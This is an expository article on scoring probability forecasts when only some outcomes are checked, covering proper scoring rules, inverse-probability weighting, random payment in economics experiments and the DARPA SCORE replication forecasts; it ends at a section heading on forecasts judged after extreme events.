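# Scoring a random sample of forecasts: spot checks, inverse-probability weights and honest probability reports

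## Scoring forecasts when only some are checked

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a patient dies within five years. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into points or money. Meteorologists began working on such rules in the 1950s, both to compare forecasters and to give them a reason to state what they believed. Statisticians and machine learning researchers now also use these rules to fit models, by maximising the score.

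Scoring a forecast requires knowing the outcome, which can take a lot of time or money to find out. A teacher who wants to know whether a student graded a classmate's essay well has to grade the essay too. A company that collects ten thousand answers from a language model may only have money for experts to verify two hundred. The usual solution is to verify and score only some cases, which is called a spot check. This can weaken the incentive to be honest, because a forecaster who knows the scheme may do better by misreporting. The scores may also misrepresent overall accuracy, because the checked cases may not resemble the others.

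How serious either worry is depends mostly on how the payer chooses which cases to check. Tossing a coin for every forecast does not discourage honest reports, but checking suspicious-looking cases more often can seriously distort them, at least if the forecaster cannot see what makes a case look suspicious. The standard remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each score by the probability that the case would be checked.

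### Reports, beliefs and proper scores

A forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports probability q. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the forecaster receives the score S(q, Y). Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the usual definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than q = p under the forecaster's own belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

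The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the squared error between report and outcome. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, write it as a reward, S(q, Y) = 1 − (q − Y)², so that higher is better. A forecaster with belief p who reports q can then expect

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals the belief p and negative otherwise. Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by the squared difference between report and belief. For a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.79 for an honest report, 0.75 for a report of 0.9, and 0.70 for a report of 1.

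Some scoring rules reward dishonest reports. If the payer used the plain distance, 1 − |q − Y|, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1. Anyone who thinks "yes" is more likely than "no" would therefore earn the most on average by claiming certainty.

The definition assumes that the forecaster cares about the expected score and that the forecast does not influence the event. The first assumption fails if only the top scorer wins a prize. Witkowski and colleagues describe a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9. The honest report wins only if the event does not happen, which the forecaster thinks is 20% likely. Any report above 0.9 would raise that chance of winning to 80%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate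 Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes the second assumption, and they show how much goes wrong without it.

### A coin toss for every forecast

Now let A be 1 if the payer checks a forecast and 0 if not, and let an unchecked forecast earn nothing. The forecaster receives A × S(q, Y). Write π for the selection probability, the chance that A = 1, and suppose that π is above zero and that A is independent of both the report and the outcome. Then

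E[A × S(q, Y)] = E[A] × E[S(q, Y)] = π × E[S(q, Y)],

and since π is a positive number that the report cannot change, the report that maximises the right-hand side is the one that maximises the full expected score, q = p.

This proof works for any strictly proper rule and any check rate above zero, even one in a thousand. A fixed payment for unchecked forecasts would not change the result, because it would only add (1 − π) times a constant.

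The more general principle is that multiplying a score by a strictly positive factor that does not depend on the forecast leaves the best forecast unchanged. It also appears in other fields, such as medical statistics, where *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) uses it to connect two versions of the Brier score. The factor must not depend on the outcome either. Witkowski and colleagues considered dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores, so that the shares could serve as chances of winning a lottery. But the sum can differ between outcomes, and forecasters would then gain by shifting their reports towards the less likely one.

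Random checks reduce the average loss from misreporting. If a forecaster's belief is 0.7 and one forecast in twenty is checked, an honest report scores 0.0395 on average and a report of 0.9 scores 0.0375. The difference is 0.002, compared with 0.04 when every forecast is checked. An honest report is still strictly best, but a forecaster who is careless or in a hurry loses very little by rounding.

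The loss is more serious for effort. Consider a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and could, with an hour's research, move to either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. If every forecast is checked, the research raises the expected Brier reward from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. If only one in twenty is checked, the expected gain falls to 0.008. A forecaster who needs a gain of at least 0.01 to justify an hour of work will skip the research and report 0.5, which is honest but not very useful. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory on the distinction between truthful reporting, which a proper rule secures, and effort, which depends on the difference in expected score between an informed and an uninformed report.

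The payer can restore the stakes by multiplying every score by 1/π, here by 20. Weighting has no other effect in this setting. The payer must be able to pay 20 units for a single good forecast, and Li and colleagues cap scores in their model because a payer cannot scale them up indefinitely.

### Checks that follow a visible feature

Payers rarely want to check cases at random. If an automatic filter flags some cases as unusual, checking those more often seems sensible. Let X be the feature that determines how likely a case is to be checked, and let π(X) be that probability.

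One formula covers what follows. As long as the report does not influence the check,

E[A × S(q, Y)] = P(A = 1) × E[S(q, Y) | A = 1],

so a forecaster paid only for checked cases does best to report the probability of the event *among checked cases*, given whatever they know. Honesty survives if that probability equals their belief. It fails if learning that a case received a check would change their mind about the outcome.

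Suppose first that the forecaster sees X before reporting, and that X carries everything that selection reveals about the outcome. For a flagged case, "the payer checked it" is then no news, because the forecaster already knows about the flag. In symbols, for any value x,

E[A × S(q, Y) | X = x] = π(x) × E[S(q, Y) | X = x].

The factor π(x) varies from case to case but is constant within each case, so the earlier proof applies unchanged and every report stays truthful without weights. This holds even if the forecaster knows much more than X, as long as the payer's random draw depends only on X.

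The same result appears in other fields under other names. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' theorem to show that if rainfall data enter a collection with a chance that depends only on the inputs available at forecast time, the probability of rain given those inputs is the same inside the collection as outside. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift. In epidemiology, *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* makes the corresponding point about patients with missing records. Dropping those patients still gives valid results if, given the variables in the model, having a complete record is independent of the outcome.

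The argument fails if the chance of a check depends on the outcome, as when critics review only the forecasts that preceded a disaster. It also fails if the chance depends on the report, as in decision markets, where forecasts influence which action is chosen and only that action's result is observed. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, handle that case by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

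### The same checks with the flag hidden

Now suppose a filter flags 20% of cases, but the forecaster can't see which ones. The event is much more common among the flagged cases, and the payer checks them ten times as often as the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Chance of the event | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Chance of a check | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
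| Share of all cases with a check and the event | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.084 |

A forecaster who cannot tell the two groups apart, but knows these figures, believes that the event has probability 0.24. That is the honest report. The payment, however, arrives only in the 14% of cases with a check, and the event happens in 0.084 of all cases together with a check. The expected Brier reward is therefore

0.084 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.056 × [1 − q²],

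which is highest at q = 0.084/0.14 = 0.6. Reporting 0.6 earns 0.106 per case on average, and reporting 0.24 earns 0.088. The forecaster makes about a fifth more money by naming a probability two and a half times too high.

Every strictly proper rule, including the Brier score, leads to a report of 0.6 here, because 0.6 is the correct probability of the event given a check. This can happen without any attempt to game the score. A forecaster who has never heard of the flag, and simply adjusts their reports to the outcomes that come back, will see the event in 60% of them and gradually move their reports to 0.6.

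### The weighting identity

The repair is to divide each checked score by its selection probability, so that the forecaster receives A × S(q, Y)/π(X). If A and Y are independent given X, and π(X) is never zero, then

E[A × S / π(X) | X] = E[A | X] × E[S | X] / π(X) = E[S | X],

because E[A | X] is π(X) by definition and cancels. Averaging over X gives

E[A × S / π(X)] = E[S].

The expected payment now equals the expected score the payer would get by checking every forecast, so a strictly proper rule is strictly proper again. The identity holds even if S is not a score. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* states it for a general function of the outcome and calls it the basic relation behind this kind of weighting.

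In the example, a check on a flagged case now counts 1/0.5 = 2 times and a check on an unflagged case counts 1/0.05 = 20 times. The event contributes 0.08 × 2 + 0.004 × 20 = 0.24 and its absence contributes 0.76, so the best report is again the honest one, 0.24. The payer achieves this without showing anyone the flag. Reporting 0.6 instead would now worsen the forecaster's average score by 0.13 per case.

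Survey statisticians had the idea first. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the result was important because it allowed unbiased estimates from such samples, provided that the statistician knows every unit's chance of inclusion and none of the chances is zero. Hansen and Hurwitz had found the analogous result for samples drawn with replacement in 1943.

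Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, estimate a population total by adding up I × y / π over all units, where y is the unit's value, π is its chance of inclusion, and I is 1 if the unit is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The values y are fixed, and only I is random, with an average of π. If the units are forecasts and the values are their scores, the formula gives the weighted total of scores. The scores count as fixed because each forecast already on file has a definite score, whether or not anyone works it out.

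With a hundred forecasts from the example, the payer expects to check 10 of the 20 flagged cases and 4 of the 80 unflagged ones. Each checked flagged case counts twice and each checked unflagged case counts 20 times, so together they represent all hundred. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* describes weights in medical research the same way, as rebalancing the complete records so that they represent the whole sample.

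### Weights when every report is already honest

A forecaster who sees the flag doesn't need weights to be honest, but the payer may still need them to measure accuracy. Even if every report is honest, the average score over checked questions can be a biased estimate of the average over all questions.

An ideal forecaster sees the flag and reports 0.8 for flagged cases and 0.1 for the rest. Their expected Brier reward is 0.84 on flagged cases, which are harder to predict, and 0.91 on the others. The average is 0.896 over all cases but only 0.86 over the checked ones, because flagged cases make up 20% of all cases and 71% of those checked. Weighting the checked scores brings the average back to 0.896.

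The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ada and Ben both see the flag and report their sincere beliefs. Ada reports 0.8 on flagged cases and 0.3 on the others, where she is too high. Ben reports 0.6 on flagged cases, where he is too low, and 0.1 on the others. Over all cases, Ben scores higher, at 0.888 against 0.864. Over the checked cases, Ada scores higher, at 0.849 against 0.831, because most of the checks fall on flagged cases, where Ben's forecasts are worse.

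Ada and Ben faced the same checks, but if the payer checks different cases for each forecaster, even two identical forecasters can receive different averages. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise they mix differences in skill with differences in how predictable the situations were. Weighting removes the part of the problem that comes from selection, but it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between two forecasters' full workloads.

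A person answering a hundred questions can treat each one separately, and since a sum of proper scores is itself proper, honesty on each question maximises the expected total. A statistical model has one set of parameters for all questions. Gneiting and Raftery describe fitting such a model by choosing the parameters that give the highest mean score over the data. If a change to the parameters improves the model's answers to flagged cases and worsens the others, whether it raises the mean score depends on how often each kind of case appears among the checks.

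This matters only if the model has to make such trades. If some setting of its parameters gives the right probability for every kind of case, that setting is best under any mixture of checks, and weights are unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) also proves that, for a large class of such problems, unweighted fitting needs less data than weighted fitting to reach the same accuracy. If no setting is right everywhere, the fitted model is a compromise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that the unweighted compromise can differ drastically from the best one for the cases that matter, and that this kind of misfit occurs in practice, even with very flexible models.

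The extreme example is a model that can output only a single number for all cases, like the forecaster who cannot see the flag. Fitting it to the checked cases gives 0.6 without weights and 0.24 with them. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces weighted training under covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, which also proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 to make the fit more stable. With a power of one half, the single-number model gives about 0.41. This is closer than 0.6 to the correct value of 0.24, and the fit depends less on a few checks with large weights.

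A developer who trains without weights should probably still use them when choosing between finished models. The usual method is cross-validation, which scores a model on data held back from training. According to the same survey, these scores are biased under covariate shift, and a weighted version by Sugiyama and colleagues removes the bias.

### What the identity requires

The payer has to know the selection probabilities. In the example, suppose the payer thinks that unflagged cases have a 10% chance of being checked when the true chance is 5%. Each check of an unflagged case then gets a weight of 10 instead of 20, and a forecaster who cannot see the flag does best by reporting 0.33 instead of 0.24. But the forecaster does not need to know the probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer make this point about decision markets, where the probabilities cancel out of the expected payoff, so forecasters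 need only trust that none of them is zero.

That last requirement is positivity, and no choice of weights can remove the need for it. If the payer never checks unflagged cases, those cases have no scores to weight. A forecaster who cannot see the flag would do best to report 0.8, the rate among flagged cases. One who can see it would have no reason to prefer any particular report on the unflagged 80% of cases. Aronow and Samii state that, in surveys, nobody can estimate the total without bias unless every unit has a known, positive chance of inclusion. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Kernel Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* treats positivity as necessary for recovering the answer at all, not just as a technical convenience.

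Metzl and colleagues give the example of SEVIR, a widely used benchmark for short-range rain forecasting. Its candidate cases did not all have a known, non-zero chance of inclusion, so researchers cannot reweight results on it to reflect ordinary weather. The identity still holds when probabilities are positive but tiny, but the total becomes very noisy because a case with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection counts a thousand times when it is selected.

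Finally, nothing outside X may influence both the check and the outcome. Statisticians call this condition missingness at random. It fails if, for example, the payer's staff check flagged cases more often but the payer's records don't include the flag. The payer then knows only that 14% of cases were checked and divides every score by 0.14. This multiplies all the payments by the same number, so the best report stays at 0.6. The payer can't detect the error from the records, because the weights match the overall rate of checks and the flag is missing.

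A payer can guarantee this condition by computing each case's chance of being checked from recorded features, then using a random number generator to decide whether to check it. If cases are checked for some other reason, such as a reviewer's hunch or a customer's complaint, the condition is an assumption. De Waal and Scholtus describe the same difficulty with opt-in online surveys and other data collected without a sampling design. The selection probabilities are usually unknown, and the people who take part are likely to differ from those who do not. Statisticians then estimate the probabilities, predict the missing values, or do both, and the result depends on how good their models are.

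## People paid for a randomly chosen few of their answers

The proofs so far assume that a forecaster cares only about the expected score and answers each question independently of the others. Experimental economists have had to find out how far this holds for people. A typical experiment asks each participant many questions, and the experimenter wants each answered as if it were the only one. Many experimenters therefore pay for only one randomly chosen answer. Scoring the others would often cost nothing extra, so the purpose of this spot check is unusual: it avoids the influence that one answer would have on another if the experimenter paid for them all.

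### One answer instead of all

Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, retells an early example from a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. A man who is hot likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he is sure to get the swim he chose, offering him a shower or a beer as well can't show which of those two he prefers on its own, because he would be comparing a swim and a shower with a swim and a beer. Savage credited W. Allen Wallis with the solution of having the man rank all three, drawing two of them at random, and giving him whichever of the two he ranked higher.

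The problem is worse when a person can use one answer to hedge against another. In another of Healy's examples, two players each choose a move and earn $1 each if their moves match. One of them also guesses the other's move and earns a further $1 if she is correct. Suppose she thinks the other player will go left with probability 0.6. If she answers honestly, she plays the move that matches left and guesses left, which pays $2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. If she plays the same move but guesses that the other player will go right, she gets exactly $1 whatever happens. Her average falls from $1.20 to $1, but a cautious player may accept that, and the experimenter then records a guess she doesn't believe. The hedge stops working if a coin toss decides which answer counts. Honest answers then give her a 60% chance of $1 whichever answer is chosen, and the false guess only lowers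 her chance to 40% when the guess is the one that counts.

Experimenters had no settled convention for how many tasks to pay for. Healy counts 59 experiments as of 2011, of which 27 had a single task. Of the rest, 18 paid for every task, eight paid for one task chosen at random, and four paid for several chosen at random.

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers (2016; journal version 2018) worked out when each method is incentive-compatible in *Incentives in Experiments*. They call a method incentive-compatible if choosing your favourite option in every problem gets you a payment you like at least as much as any other set of answers would, and strictly more than any set that includes a non-favourite.

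Suppose a die roll picks which of six problems is paid. The participant's answers are then a list of six prizes, one for each face. Statewise monotonicity is the assumption that people prefer one list to another if it is at least as good on every face and better on at least one. If the participant changes the third answer from their favourite to something else, only the prize for rolling a three changes, and it gets worse, so a monotonic person will reject the new list. The participant doesn't have to maximise expected money or expected utility, or even know the die's odds, as long as every face is possible, which is the positivity condition again.

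The harder half of the theorem is that random selection is essentially the only scheme that works if the experimenter assumes monotonicity and nothing more. The experimenter can then be sure that someone will reject a list only if another list is at least as good on every face. So the payment on each face has to be the participant's favourite among everything that could have been paid on that face, and the experimenter has to be able to work out that favourite from the answers. Paying for one of the actual choices satisfies this. The word "essentially" is needed because a fixed bonus on some faces also satisfies it, as does paying a choice that the answers imply. For example, someone who picks x over y, x over z and y over z has shown that they like x best of the three. With no assumption about how people compare such lists, only an experiment with a single problem is safe.

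Paying for every answer is incentive-compatible under a different condition, which Healy and his co-authors call "no complementarities at the top". It requires that you prefer the bundle of your favourite options from each question to every other bundle you could have chosen. Hedging violates this condition, and so does a change in appetite for risk after a large win on an earlier question. A payer who checks several forecasts and adds up the scores also needs a version of it, because forecasters can then use one checked answer to hedge another.

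### What a cautious forecaster reports

A forecasting question is also a choice from a menu, with one bet for each possible report q. Random selection gets the answer the person would have given if that were the only question, but that answer may not be what they believe. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 on either outcome, while a report further from 0.5 earns more on one outcome and less on the other. Someone who dislikes risk will therefore move their reports towards 0.5, even if there is only one question and the payer always checks it.

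Random checks don't change this distortion. If u(x) is the value that the forecaster puts on receiving x, the forecaster maximises the expected value of u(S) instead of S. The random draw doesn't change the best report, for the same reason as before.

Inverse-probability weights can make matters worse, because they raise the stakes. A convenient case is the utility function u(x) = −exp(−rx), where a higher r means more aversion to risk. If each point of Brier reward pays m dollars, the best report solves

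ln[q/(1 − q)] + rm(2q − 1) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

When r or m is zero, this gives q = p. A forecaster with r = 0.1 would accept 49 cents in place of an even chance of $1, and about $5.70 in place of an even chance of $20. If they believe an event has probability 0.9 and each point pays $1, they report 0.89, a negligible difference. If the payer checks one forecast in twenty and multiplies the payment by 20 to compensate, the forecaster reports 0.76.

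Unequal weights then produce unequal distortions. In the example above, the weights were 2 for flagged cases and 20 for unflagged ones. If this forecaster could see the flag, the same belief of 0.9 would become a report of about 0.89 on a flagged case and 0.76 on an unflagged one. A forecaster who sees the flag doesn't need weights to be honest, so the weights would create a new problem.

How much the stakes matter depends on the person. Someone who values a payment at its square root, regardless of what else they own, reports 0.83 when they believe the probability is 0.9, however much all the payments are scaled up or down. Weighting therefore doesn't distort their reports further, but the original distortion is larger.

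### Paying in lottery tickets

The usual remedy is to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui set out one version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). With the Brier reward it works as follows. The payer computes the score, which lies between 0 and 1, then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the number is below the score. The forecaster's expected utility is

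u(0) + E[S(q, Y)] × [u(prize) − u(0)].

A person's attitude to risk affects only the last bracket, which their report can't change. Anyone who prefers winning the prize to not winning it therefore does best by maximising their expected score, which they do by reporting their belief.

Tickets also work well with spot checks. A weighted score of S/π(X) can be far above 1, too large to be a probability, but the payer can multiply every weight by the smallest selection probability. In the flagged example, a checked flagged case then wins the prize with probability S/10, and a checked unflagged case with probability S. The overall chance of winning is 0.05 × E[S], so an honest report is again best, and the payer never owes more than one prize per check. The incentive is weak, though. If a forecaster's belief is 0.9 and the answer is certain to be checked, an honest report wins 91% of the time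 and a report of 0.76 wins 89%. An overall factor of 0.05 reduces that difference to a tenth of a percentage point.

People do not always respond to tickets as the theory predicts. Hossain and Okui found that participants' reports were closer to the true probabilities under their rule than under an ordinary quadratic payment. But David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), found that giving participants information about the incentives made their reports less truthful. When they offered people the underlying lotteries without mentioning beliefs, most did not choose the theoretically best one. The errors tended towards the middle of the scale, as they would under the risk aversion that tickets were supposed to correct for. A payer who uses tickets should probably tell people plainly that honesty is in their interest,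 and test whether explaining the lottery in detail helps or confuses them.

### Do people take each question separately?

Healy describes an example, going back to Charles Holt in 1986, in which a reasonable person violates statewise monotonicity. A gamble pays $3 or nothing with equal chances. The participant chooses between the gamble and $1, then between the gamble and $2, and a coin decides which choice counts. Suppose they prefer $2 to the gamble and the gamble to $1. Honest answers give them a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. If they claim to prefer the $1, they get $1 or $2 with equal chances. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer that, because they always get at least $1.

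They would be tempted to answer dishonestly only if they merged the coin and the gamble into a single lottery. Someone who considered each side of the coin separately would see that the honest answer is better on one side and makes no difference on the other. So random payment can fail with people who both merge lotteries and depart from expected utility. Healy cites a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which only 1% of participants belonged to a related group, people who merged lotteries but disliked bets with unknown odds. However, Halevy paid participants for all four of their answers, and Healy asks whether that was itself incentive-compatible.

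The direct test compares random payment with a single paid question. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, list earlier experiments of this kind: six found behaviour consistent with incentive compatibility, five found evidence against it and two were mixed. Most had small samples and compared different groups of people, whereas Calford and Chakraborty observed the same people under both schemes. They told 1,003 online participants at the start that they would be paid for either part A or part B, with equal chances. Part A was an ordinary experiment with random payment. Participants then learned which part would pay, and in part B answered one question that, unknown to them, repeated one from part A. For those paid for part B, this answer determined everything they earned.

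The experiment focused on four decisions. The first was between $5 for sure and an 80% chance of $7. The second was between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7, which is the first choice with all the chances divided by four. The third offered the same odds in two stages, and in the fourth participants earned more if they correctly picked the picture with more black dots. Random payment distorted the distribution of answers in two of the four decisions, and the joint distribution in five of the six pairs of decisions. A separate group of 490 people, who faced only one paid choice, answered much as the others had in part B, so the two-part design is less likely to have caused the differences.

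The distortion was large enough to affect a test of expected utility theory, which predicts that people will choose the safer option in both of the first two decisions or the riskier option in both. Under random payment, 59% did so. After replacing the distorted answers with those from part B, Calford and Chakraborty estimated the figure at 69% (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%). An experimenter who used only random payment would have underestimated how consistent people were. Calford and Chakraborty also stress that people's answers are noisy, so every test of this kind depends on some assumption about the noise.

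Random payment can also change people's choices when their beliefs are vague. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) showed participants two bags with two chips each. The known bag held one red chip and one blue, and the unknown bag could hold any mixture of the two colours. Participants could bet on the known bag for €10 or on the unknown one for €10.20, so choosing the known bag meant giving up 20 cents to avoid unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Among 84 people who picked a colour and made a single paid choice, about 50% chose the known bag. Another 350 people made two or six choices, covering bets on both colours, and were paid for one at random. Only 25% to 29% of them showed ambiguity aversion.

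The coin toss had provided a hedge against the unknown odds. Someone who bets on the unknown bag for both red and blue has a 50% chance of €10.20 whichever chip comes out, because the random draw selects the bet on that colour half the time. Baillon and his co-authors infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the whole experiment as one problem, while the other half took each choice separately. Half of the groups under random payment drew the sealed envelope containing the paying question before choosing, which made little difference. The participants who combined their choices therefore seem to have violated statewise monotonicity.

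The bag with unknown contents is the more realistic model of forecasting. A forecaster with a definite probability in mind gains nothing from this hedge, but one who feels that the chance is "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7" may answer differently when several related questions share one random payment.

These experiments compare random payment with a single paid question, which isn't a practical option for a payer with hundreds of questions and a limited number of people. The alternative is usually to pay for every answer. Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Brianna Halladay reviewed that comparison in *Experimental Methods: Pay One or Pay All* (2016) and concluded that paying for only a subset works at least as well as paying for all, and can work better. So random payment can distort answers and still be a better method than paying for all of them.

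### Betting on 3,000 research claims

SCORE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), applied random payment on a much larger scale. It aimed to give thousands of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences a confidence score, showing how likely each was to hold up if other researchers tested it on new data. In the comments under *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a project member estimated that a full replication costs about $10,000 and a forecast about $660. At those prices, replicating 3,000 claims would cost $30 million and forecasting them about $2 million. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme planned to test about 5% of the claims and use the results to evaluate the scores.

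Two teams collected human forecasts. The repliCATS project organised discussions. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, reports that participants gave judgements in two rounds under a structured group protocol, and that the team combined them mathematically in 38 ways. The other team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and a betting market with prizes. It told forecasters in the invitation that an independent team would choose about 200 of the 3,000 claims at random for testing.

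*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the market's rules. Each monthly round covered about 300 claims, and each participant received 300 points to spend on "yes" and "no" shares. A share earned one point if researchers tested the claim and the result matched the share. If nobody tested the claim, all its shares earned nothing. Participants lost any points they had not invested by the end of the round.

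Suppose a trader believes that a claim will replicate with probability p, a "yes" share costs c, and the chance of a test is π. A point spent on "yes" returns πp/c on average, and a point spent on "no" returns π(1 − p)/(1 − c). The chance of a test cancels when the trader compares the two, so it doesn't affect which side they take. But it doesn't cancel when they compare claims with different chances of being tested. Suppose two "yes" shares both cost 0.5, and the trader believes 0.7 for the first claim and 0.6 for the second. If the second is twice as likely to be tested, it returns more per point, so the trader has reason to ignore the first claim even though its price is further from what they believe. Uneven testing therefore draws traders with a fixed budget of points away from claims that are hard to test.

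The organisers knew about this, and at first they asked forecasters whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be selected. They also planned to examine whether traders held more shares in the claims that researchers went on to test. Halfway through, they changed the rules so that, from the sixth round on, shares also paid out if researchers tested a claim on existing data from a similar source, not only if they collected new data.

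The stakes for each claim were low. The original plan set aside about $900 for each claim researchers tested, with ten expected per round. Spread over 300 claims, that is $30 of expected prize money per claim, shared among all traders. The organisers divided the prize pool in proportion to the points participants had earned, so a point was worth more when other people had earned few. Witkowski and colleagues noted this weakness in schemes that divide each score by everyone's total.

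About a third of the planned prize money was for the surveys and did not depend on replications. Replication Markets scored the surveys with a surrogate scoring rule, which builds a stand-in for the missing outcome from other participants' reports, estimates the stand-in's bias and corrects the score for it. Gordon and colleagues explain that honest reporting maximises the expected surrogate score. However, the prizes of $80, $40, $20 and $20 went to the four highest scorers in each batch of ten claims, which can reward exaggeration, as in other contests for the top places.

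The *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) reports that Replication Markets paid out $142,000 on 121 resolved questions, of which 12 concerned overall replication rates and 30 concerned papers on COVID-19. One of the most successful traders, who made about $10,000, started with a statistical model of which studies replicate, but later dropped it because predicting price movements was more profitable than betting on his own best guess. A trader who buys before a price rise can sell at a gain and then invest more points, even if nobody ever tests the claim. The same trader complained that good forecasters could not build up their winnings between rounds, since each round began with a fresh allowance and results came only at the end. This delay is another drawback of sparse and slow checks, because traders who had been right could not gain more influence in the market.

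### How researchers chose the claims to test

The choice of claims began with a random sample of 3,900 papers, balanced by journal and year, of which 1,500 became eligible for replication (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). The organisers then looked for research teams with the right skills, equipment and interest, and Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample stopped being random at this step. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164. Which papers they tested depended mainly on whether a replication was feasible with the available time and money.

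Their figures make it possible to work out how likely an eligible paper in each field was to get a completed test.

| Field | Eligible papers | Papers tested | Chance of a test | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 36 | 12.2% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 255 | 24 | 9.4% | 42.5% |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 7.6% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 7.1% | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 15.7% | 49.0% |
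| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| All | 1,500 | 164 | 10.9% | 49.3% |

Researchers were more than twice as likely to test a psychology paper as a political science paper. Inverse-probability weights correct for this by giving each tested psychology paper a weight of about 6 and each tested political science paper a weight of about 14. The weights raise the overall replication rate only from 49.3% to 49.9%, because replication rates did not differ much between the fields that researchers tested often and those they tested rarely.

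Weighting by field doesn't correct for differences within a field. A short online experiment is easier to repeat than a study that followed families for ten years, and nobody recorded the chance that a team would be willing to repeat a given paper's study. Tyner and colleagues remark that it is easy to argue that expensive studies should replicate more often, less often or equally often. Missingness at random is an assumption here, and a payer who wanted to rely on it would also need data on cost and difficulty for the untested papers.

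This does less harm to honesty than to measurement. Forecasters could see what kind of study they were judging, so most of them would have learned little more about its result from the fact that researchers had managed to test it. Their incentive also depended on what they expected. The organisers had told them that the choice would be random, so anyone who believed this had no reason to bet differently from what they thought.

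### What 37 checks can establish

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and 33 co-authors compared the two teams' forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Each team combined its forecasts in several ways. Across these methods, Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives only each team's best figure and swaps the two, reporting 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS.

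With 37 checks and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 37) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 90%. This is enough to conclude that the forecasts were better than coin tosses. It is not enough to rank the teams: 28 correct answers out of 37 make 76% and 29 make 78%, so the best results differ by a single claim. The best of several methods, picked after the results are in, will also tend to look better than it is, which makes the medians a safer guide.

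The programme planned to validate the forecasts on 5% of the 3,000 claims, which would have given 150 checks and a standard error of about 3.5 points. It checked only 37, so each checked claim stood for about 81 others. The standard error also covers only the chance variation in which claims were drawn. If the 37 claims were easier to predict than the rest because they were easier to replicate, the accuracy figure would be too high, and the size of that error can't be calculated from those 37 results.

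## Forecasts judged only after extreme events

Researchers in SCORE chose claims mainly by how practical they were to test, but in public life people usually look back at a forecast because of what happened next. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors put scientists on trial for not warning the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six of them and a government official to six years in prison each. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

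Courts don't try seismologists after a year without a major earthquake. If forecasts are reviewed only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and a forecaster who honestly gives small probabilities will look incompetent at every review. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

### The distorted report

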